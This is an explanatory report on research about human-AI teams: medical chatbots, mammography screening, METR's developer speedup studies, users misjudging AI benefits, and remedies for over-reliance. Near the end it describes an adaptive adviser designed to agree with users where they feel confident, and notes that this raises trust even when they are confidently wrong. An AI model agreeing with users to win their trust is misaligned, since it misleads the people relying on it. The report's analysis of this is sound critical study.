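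The organisers also had questions written so that people and AI would have different strengths, which keeps the overlap between their errors low. The AIs' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%, so the best one might have come close to the teams' 81.7% if it had answered every question alone.

Although the overall rates were low, players failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other AI had the right one.

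### An inventory game where people added value

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people in a classroom experiment decided how much stock to order in each period of a simulated business. Each person played three games with different kinds of help. In one, they saw a standard ordering algorithm's recommendation. In another, they saw the recommendation and reasoning of a language model that had access to the algorithm. In the third, the language model placed the orders and the person could give it guidance every four periods.

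| Who decided | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person with the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Person with the language model's recommendation | 0.534 |
| Language model with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with the language model's help scored about 10% higher than people without it or the model alone, whichever did better. The people without it still had the ordering algorithm, so the result shows what the language model adds to an existing tool.

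People seem to have helped by noticing problems the model didn't account for. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on the way. The model sometimes followed the algorithm's advice, and people corrected for this by ordering more. They also adjusted orders after sudden changes in demand and for the fashion season. But occasional guidance was no better than leaving the model alone, so it mattered that people could change each order.

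A higher average doesn't prove that any player did better with the AI than both the player and the AI would have done alone. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the average would rise even though nobody outperformed both. Baek and colleagues couldn't check this directly because nobody played the same game both with and without the language model.

Instead, they calculated the smallest share of people who must have benefited. Let *F*_a(*t*) be the share of people for whom the better of their solo score and the AI's score is at most *t*, and let *F*_b(*t*) be the share who score at most *t* with the AI's help. Then:

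$$P(\text{a person benefits}) \ge \max_t\,\bigl[F_a(t) - F_b(t)\bigr]$$

For example, suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less even if each were given the higher of their own solo score and the AI's. If only 30% score 0.5 or less when working with the AI, at least 40% must have done better than they or the AI could have done alone. In the three games, this minimum was 60%, 30% and 36%.

By this stricter standard, however, the average gain was smaller, at 0.048 in one game, 0.022 in another and −0.012 in the third. Only the first was statistically significant. Some people benefited in every game, but others must have done worse than they or the AI would have done alone.

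### Chatbots and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for people without expertise. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked which conditions might be the cause and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

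When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

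The information got lost in two places. First, people often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their success rate when given the full description.

Second, people often didn't pick out the right suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, and 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the full set of suggestions. This was partly a failure to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but better-calibrated trust would not have recovered the symptoms that people never mentioned.

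The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% overstates how much people's involvement reduced accuracy, because doctors had written the descriptions that the models received, and a patient at home has no such summary. The comparison with the control group is a fairer test of whether the chatbots helped. The participants were also only imagining an illness. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted well how people would do, so developers would need to test those models with real users.

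### AI in breast cancer screening

In a large Swedish trial, AI helped experts in real medical practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of the two methods, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

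Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI support didn't cause more false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' workload.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference of about 11 cancers among the roughly 53,000 women in each group. The trial's design could establish that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, which is a weaker claim than that it was better.

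These results answer the question about augmentation, at least for this screening programme. They can't show complementarity, because the AI didn't read any group's scans alone. On its own, it might have done worse than the radiologists with AI, or just as well.

The trial also used AI differently from most laboratory experiments. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sorted scans by risk, sending low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read. They still had to judge how far to trust that support, but part of the benefit may have come from the sorting, which didn't depend on their trust.

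## Whether users can tell how much AI is helping them

People who use AI at work or at home rarely have a controlled trial to tell them how much it helps. They have to judge for themselves, and that judgment affects how often they use it and what they will pay for it. For time saved, the perception gap (believed benefit minus measured benefit) is:

$$\text{perception gap} = (\hat t_H - \hat t_A) - (t_H - t_A)$$

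Here *t*_H is the time a task takes without AI, *t*_A is the time it takes with AI, and the hats mark what the person believes. Suppose an analyst thinks a report took her two hours with AI and would have taken four without it. It actually took two and a half hours and would have taken three without AI. She believes AI saved her two hours when it saved half an hour, so the gap is an hour and a half.

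The same terms can be regrouped to show where the error comes from:

$$\text{perception gap} = (\hat t_H - t_H) + (t_A - \hat t_A)$$

The analyst overestimated her unaided time by an hour and underestimated her time with AI by half an hour.

She could correct the second error by timing herself, but not the first, because she never wrote the report without AI. Writing it again without AI wouldn't be a fair test, since she would already know what to say. Comparing it with her other reports wouldn't be one either, since she probably uses AI on the ones where she expects it to help.

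A user could measure how much time AI saves her by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, but her tasks would vary so much in length that she would need hundreds of them. If they take two hours on average, with a standard deviation of two hours, she would need about 400 tasks with AI and 400 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving. Researchers solve this by pooling data from many people and tasks, which gives them the average benefit but not the benefit to any one person.

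### The speedup illusion on simple tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured all four quantities in the formula using 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or summarising a short text. One sample of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take. Another sample of 1,001 people did the tasks, after being randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot (GPT-4o).

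| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People overestimated how much time AI saved them by 48 seconds. About 43 of those seconds came from underestimating how long the tasks took with AI, and only 5 from overestimating how long they took without it. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

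When people used AI, most of the time went to steps they did themselves, with an average of 49 seconds on prompting and 38 seconds on reading and using the response. For a simple sum such as 27 plus 56, someone who can do it mentally will finish before they could type the question.

The saving people expected depended on the kind of help. Those asked to imagine help from another, highly intelligent participant predicted that it would cut the time only from 94 to 83 seconds.

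#### Effort and time

AI made the tasks easier, but by less than people had predicted. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the effort at 2.36 without AI and 1.74 with it, a reduction of 0.62 points compared with the predicted 0.90.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 1,237 people. Tasks took 58 seconds longer with AI than people had predicted, while predictions of unaided time were accurate on average. AI reduced effort by 0.61 points but did not significantly reduce time overall. The two papers share a design, a recruitment platform and many tasks, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

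Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saving effort for saving time. On one logic problem in the smaller paper, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer, largely because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. People made their predictions without doing the tasks, so the ease of doing them with AI could have misled them only through memories of using AI before.

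An experiment in the larger paper comes closer to testing the effect of experience. Some people started by doing two tasks with AI, and others started by doing two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, even though the people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't.

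In the experiment with coloured dots, people learned to correct for an overconfident AI because they found out after every trial whether it had been right. Participants here weren't told how long the other method would have taken them, so using AI gave them little reason to change their minds about its speed. Some may also have kept choosing it out of habit, whatever they thought about its speed.

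People may not notice how often they use AI either. In a third experiment, one group said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, while a separate group with a chatbot available used it for 47%. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

These errors of under a minute are weak evidence about longer work. Spending 49 seconds on a prompt takes up more than half the total time on one of these tasks but a negligible part of an afternoon's programming. In the smaller paper, AI already saved people 26 seconds on the harder versions of the tasks.

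### Software developers in early 2025

The best-known evidence of a perception gap in professional work comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR also reports that the developers overestimated the benefit to their speed by about 40 percentage points, so they thought AI had cut their time by roughly 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have believed they finished in about 80 minutes when they took 119.

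The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. The interval for the slowdown barely excludes zero, and only 16 developers took part. But even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the low end of the interval, their estimates were still off by more than 20 points.

The slowdown occurred when programmers used AI tools from early 2025 on projects they already knew well, so it does not establish how AI affects programmers today.

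### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025. By then, many developers were using agents that write and run code with little supervision. METR recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
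| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

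An experiment can miss a large benefit if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and two take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI would cut her total from 56 hours to 20. If she submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no benefit. One participant said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

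His figure of 20 hours is an estimate, however, and the first experiment found that such estimates were wrong. METR knows that developers expected AI to help a lot with the missing tasks, but not whether it would have. A tenfold difference is unlikely to be entirely a misjudgment, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but developers' reluctance to give up AI is weak evidence of how much time it saves them.

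Agents also made time harder to record. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while she waits. If she counts all of that time towards both tasks, AI will seem slower than it was. Some participants said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how much testing or documentation they added. Comparing hours doesn't measure that difference.

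METR believes, partly from conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It says its data are only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

### Speed and value

Developers may give very different estimates of how much AI helps them depending on whether they are asked about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

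These answers are consistent, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks much faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on her main project. With AI, she does the same work in 30 hours and spends the other ten building data dashboards that would have taken her 80 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say she is three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much to her as 16 hours of project work, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours' worth to 56, a factor of 1.4.

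Even the question about speed has two reasonable answers in this example. The researcher is a third faster on the work she would have done anyway (30 hours instead of 40), but three times as fast on her new mix of tasks. METR suspects that people often answer with the new mix in mind. An employer who hears "three times as fast" and expects three times the results will be disappointed, even though the researcher hasn't misjudged anything.

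The value figures may still be too high. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier perception gap and corrected for it, but acknowledges that they might have overcorrected or might do work that AI helps with less. METR also examined the seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It was able to look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

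People found the questions hard, too. METR designed two of the three value questions to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

The median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The difference between the two results is not a perception gap, because they come from different people and the respondents estimated value while METR measured time.

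Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments have. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys are more recent, so the gap doesn't prove that the surveys exaggerate. METR's own experiment from early 2025 is the only field study it knows of that collected both survey and experimental figures from the same people on the same measure.

### Guessing one's own score

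In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people know how well they perform with AI. In their first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each. In the second, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
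|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People with AI overestimated their scores by almost 4 points, even though the researchers had promised those in the second study a bonus for guessing accurately. (Everyone received the bonus in the end.) People without AI overestimated their scores by just as much, although the title of Aalto University's announcement of the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the overestimation to AI.

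An inflated guess about one's score is not the same as a perception gap. To misjudge the benefit of AI, a person has to be more wrong about the score with AI than about the score without it:

$$\text{perception gap} = (\hat s_A - s_A) - (\hat s_H - s_H)$$

Here *s* is a score, and the subscripts and hats mean the same as before. In the second study, the gap is 3.8 − 3.9, or about zero. AI raised the average score by 3.6 points, and the average guess was 3.5 points higher in the group that used AI.

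In the first study, the researchers also asked AI users what they would have scored alone. Their average answer was 11.6, while an earlier sample of 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.45. The users believed AI had raised their scores by 4.9 points, but the actual gain was about 3.5, so they overestimated it by about 1.4 points. This figure depends on the earlier sample having scored about what these users would have scored without AI.

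Comparing the two groups in points is complicated because people with AI scored higher and so had less room to overestimate. Someone who scores 13.3 out of 20 can overestimate by at most 6.7 points, while someone who scores 9.7 can overestimate by up to 10.3. Fernandes and colleagues analyzed the first study with a statistical model that accounts for this limit, and found more upward bias in the AI group than in the earlier sample. AI may therefore make people somewhat more optimistic about their scores, but by much less than the headline figure of 4 points.

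#### Low scorers and high scorers

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves the most. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the effect disappears when people use AI. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that low and high scorers in their study overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

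In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by an average of 4.5 points (they guessed 15.3 and scored 10.8), and the highest-scoring group by 1.7 points (they guessed 17.7 and scored 16). In the study's statistical model, the same upward bias for everyone is enough to produce this difference, because high scorers are already near the maximum. In the earlier sample without AI, low scorers were further off than a uniform bias would explain.

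AI users had some sense of how well they had done. Those who scored higher tended to guess that they had scored higher, with a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But AI users were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

#### Knowing more about AI

In the first study, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more (a correlation of 0.21). Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, summarises this in Aalto University's announcement as higher AI literacy bringing more overconfidence.

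The data support a narrower claim. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's errors, and the other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use, were not significantly related to those errors. The questionnaire also relies on self-ratings, so people who rate their knowledge generously may rate their test scores generously too, without either causing the other.

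In their smaller paper, Yu and colleagues found that neither how often people used AI nor their attitude towards it predicted how badly they misjudged its speed. Knowledge of AI and experience with it don't seem to protect people from these errors, but there is little evidence that they cause the errors either.

The logic test also has limits. As Dolan points out, participants had to use ChatGPT on every question, whereas most users choose when to ask. Participants mostly asked only once per question, often by pasting the question in. They got no feedback, while a programmer who sees her code fail has a much better idea of how well she has done.

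### Self-ratings after the AI has gone

A later study, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), examined how people rate themselves once they no longer have an AI to help. Participants played the endings of three games of Othello, a board game won by the player with more discs at the end. In the first game, 111 people could consult an AI coach with access to the best move, and 100 played alone. Everyone played the other two games alone.

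| | Had AI in the first game | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| First game, discs out of 64 | 27.3 | 21.5 |
| First game, self-rated success out of 7 | 3.14 | 2.01 |
| Later games, self-rated success out of 7 | 2.95 | 2.51 |

People played better with the coach and rightly rated themselves higher. In the later games, those who had used it finished only 0.25 discs ahead on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they still rated their own success significantly higher than the others did.

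In those later games, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their scores about equally in both groups (0.41 for former AI users and 0.43 for the rest). This is some evidence that a single session with AI doesn't damage people's ability to tell a good performance from a bad one. Nobody had AI in those games, so the results don't show how well people can judge themselves while using it.

A correlation also doesn't show whether people rate themselves too highly overall, because it would be the same if everyone added a point to their rating. This is how former AI users could track their scores as well as the others did and still judge those scores more favorably. They may have carried over a feeling of success from the first game, much as people carry trust in an AI from one task to the next.

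### Misjudging a benefit is different from not having one

The results on developers and simple tasks are often cited as evidence for two separate claims, that AI doesn't help and that its users overestimate how much it helps. The table compares the average believed and measured benefits in each experiment.

| | Believed benefit | Measured benefit | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, early 2025 | About 20% less time | 19% more time | About 40 points |
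| Simple tasks, larger paper | 56 seconds saved | 7.5 seconds saved | 48 seconds |
| Logic questions, Study 1 | 4.9 points gained | 3.5 points gained | 1.4 points |
| Logic questions, Study 2 | 3.5 points gained | 3.6 points gained | About zero |

Only the developers did worse with AI on average. The people answering logic questions gained a great deal from it, whether or not they accurately judged how much. A company that took AI away from its staff because they overestimated it could lose a real improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments also found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it.

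The size of the gap between perceived and actual benefit doesn't show how large the benefit is. A developer who believes AI has cut her working time by 50%, when the real figure is 30%, overestimates the savings by 20 percentage points but is still much faster than before. As tools improve, the benefit can grow while users keep overestimating it. They could also start to underestimate it, for instance if they judge much better tools by the slowdown they remember from early 2025.

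The believed benefits in the table aren't all of the same kind, either. Those for simple tasks are forecasts, mostly from people who hadn't done the tasks. The figure for the second logic study is the difference between two groups' guesses, and no individual estimated what AI had added. The developers' estimates are closest to showing a perception gap in the ordinary sense, since the developers used AI in their own work and misjudged its effect, but there were only 16 of them.

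Self-reports are therefore poor evidence of how much time AI saves, especially when nobody has measured how long the work would take without it. They are better evidence of effort, which users feel directly. People doing simple tasks correctly predicted how little effort they would need with AI, but predicted that the tasks would take half as long as they did. Making a task easier without making it faster may still help someone at the end of a long day, and measuring only time would miss that benefit.

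## What brings trust closer to actual performance

A remedy for over-reliance can help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, or it can just make them more reluctant to accept any answer. Reluctance leads them to reject some right answers too, so it helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. An experiment that reports only a fall in over-reliance can't show which effect the remedy had.

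Schemmer and colleagues measure how often people follow right advice and how often they resist wrong advice. The sum of these two rates can show whether people have become better at telling right advice from wrong, because it rises only when they do. Sums are best compared within an experiment, because some studies count only the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI.

### Phrases that express uncertainty

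A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" should prompt people to check an answer before they accept it. In an experiment run in September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's AI search engine, which were right on four of the eight questions. Half of the answers began with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems") for one group and with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but it seems") for another.

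People whose AI expressed doubt in the first person got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those whose AI never expressed doubt. When the AI expressed doubt impersonally, people got 67.9% right, which was not significantly better than with no doubt. The difference in accuracy between the two wordings wasn't significant either, so we can't conclude that first-person wording works better. People without any AI scored 74.2%, so the hedges reduced the harm from the AI's bad advice but didn't make the AI useful.

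The table compares hedged and plain answers within the two groups that saw both. On yes-or-no questions, a correct response means the person agreed with the AI if it was right and rejected its answer if it was wrong.

| Wording of the answer | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain | 92.2% | 43.6% | 135.8% |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 52.0% | 141.2% |
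| Impersonal group, plain | 94.8% | 32.8% | 127.6% |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 48.0% | 131.1% |

The totals rose only slightly. The experimenters had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Any real improvement must have come from how people responded to the hedges. People in the first-person group, for example, did their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones.

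On these figures, a randomly placed first-person hedge would stop helping once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and an impersonal hedge would stop helping at about 57%. Hedges that appear mostly on wrong answers should help much more. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when the AI did not hedge).

The phrase an AI uses to express uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on the AI 4% of the time when it said "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". With only 25 people, each person moves these figures by 4 points. But nearly all the phrases containing "maybe" scored 8% or less, so if a model gave an answer a 60% chance of being right and said "maybe", most people would not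 rely on that answer.

### Explanations

If people can see why an AI gave an answer, they should be able to notice when its reasoning is faulty. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested this idea on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law school admission questions. Each condition had about 100 people. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the words that supported the answer or gave a short argument written by an expert.

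On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly change accuracy on any of the tasks.

This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations made people rely on the AI more whether or not it was right. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

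The study also tested an adaptive version, which presented arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

People still liked the better explanations. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when it came with only the AI's confidence. A company that chose between the two by surveying users would pick the explanations, even though they didn't improve accuracy.

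In the two review tasks, people found out after each answer whether they were right. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that explanations work best under those conditions. The two findings are compatible, because the teams here beat both people alone and the AI alone, though they didn't need explanations to do it.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes whether an explanation makes sense to a reader, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps the reader achieve a goal. The thesis uses this distinction to show why explanations can mislead, since one that makes sense can still fail on the other two criteria. A language model can usually write a sensible-sounding case for a wrong answer, so how well the case reads is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

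### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other ways of presenting advice. Each of 400 people answered two law school questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The experimenters chose the advice so that it was right about half the time on the law school questions.

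For one group, every piece of advice was followed by a sentence telling them to verify it. Another group saw the model's lowest-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table gives the results for law school questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Total |
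|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 110% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 127% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 114% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 121% |

Highlighting and implied answers helped people resist wrong advice, but people also seemed to follow right advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' combined measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

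That result is weak evidence for disclaimers. The researchers tested the combined measure 12 times across the two tasks, and one significant result in 12 could easily be due to chance. No design improved the measure in the jar task. A disclaimer that appears under every answer also doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

The other designs had clearer drawbacks. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it made them less confident. In the jar task, people given implied answers had to finish the AI's calculation themselves. The share who moved their estimate towards helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the answer.

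### Answering before the AI does

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to think again. But this isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and when participants given plain advice initially disagreed with advice that was wrong, they still switched to it 56% of the time.

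*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared designs that show the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately with three designs that make people think. In the first of these three, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose which ingredient to remove to cut carbohydrates, and picked a replacement. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

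When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with designs that prompted them to think, and 64% of the time with designs that showed its answer immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with the first kind of design and 8% with the second, while people without AI did so 49% of the time on the same questions. But accuracy over all the questions was about the same for both kinds of design, at 57% and 56%.

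These figures imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The total of right advice followed and wrong advice resisted therefore rose from about 108% to 119%, so discrimination did improve. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and a small loss on the common cases cancelled most of a large gain on the rare ones. If the same effects held with a better AI, the thinking designs would lower accuracy once it was right more than about 79% of the time. (This is a rough estimate, because it relies on rounded averages and on a small loss that the study didn't test directly.)

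The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that answering first is the best of them. On the full decision, which included the replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with the thinking designs and 30% with the immediate ones, and that difference wasn't significant either.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The averages support this only weakly. People found these designs more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but their wish to use the system often was not significantly lower (3.62 versus 3.78). People who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation is clearer evidence, but it could simply mean that trusting people follow more bad advice.

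Designs that prompt people to think may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the full decision right more often with these designs (11% instead of 2%), while the gain for everyone else was not significant. Both groups got better at finding the ingredient, however.

### Telling users what the model can't do

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge an AI more accurately after learning about its limits. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin marks, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy.

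Participants first read one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had examples in which the AI was confident, one had examples in which it was unsure, and one had an example of each. The fifth also had an example of each, and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could sharply change the AI's output even though the skin mark was the same.

Only the introduction about limits reliably changed people's trust in individual assessments compared with the one without examples. Whether it improved calibration depended on which measure of the AI's performance the researchers compared trust with. Its effect also didn't differ significantly from that of the introduction with the same kinds of examples but no demonstration of limits, so the warning may not have caused even the change in trust.

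Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out which assessments were right.

Participants saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the AI's performance, but much of the effect may come from how calibration is calculated. Someone who rates every assessment 70% is perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and 20 points off on a set where it is right half the time, even if they notice no difference. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

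Participants in the experiment didn't have to accept or reject an assessment, so it can't show whether knowing the AI's limits improves reliance. A general warning seems unlikely to help. Skitka's students knew their automated aid could fail and followed it anyway, and Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why an aid might err could increase unwarranted trust. If the warning were about a recognisable kind of case, such as blurred photographs, people would at least know which assessments to check.

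### Advisers that adapt to the user

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) change the AI itself rather than how it presents its advice. They start from evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. People may therefore stop listening to an AI that corrects their confident mistakes, even in cases where they need its help.

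One system combines two models. The first is trained to match people's judgments on cases where people are usually confident, and the second is trained to be right on cases where people are usually unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

In Amin and colleagues' model of behaviour, a person follows the AI on cases she is unsure about as often as it agrees with her on cases she is sure about. Suppose she is unsure about 50 of 100 cases, and would get 40% of those right alone, while the AI would get 80% right. If the AI agrees with her on 80% of the cases she is sure about, she gets 36 of the 50 unsure cases right. If it agrees with her on 98%, she gets almost 40 right.

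The researchers tested the system with simulated people on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds. The simulated people's errors and confidence came from data on real people, but their willingness to follow the AI came from the rule in the example, which assumes that agreement increases trust. The team was right 69.1% of the time with a standard AI and 75.1% with the adaptive system. The adaptive system alone was right 82.6% of the time, so adding the simulated person lowered accuracy.

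Even if real people behaved this way, the method would not calibrate their trust. It raises trust by agreeing with them, including when they are confidently wrong. Agreement from a model trained to agree is much weaker evidence that a person is right than agreement from an independent adviser. The simulation can't measure the harm this does, because its simulated people never change their minds when they feel sure.

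### How feedback and incentives compare

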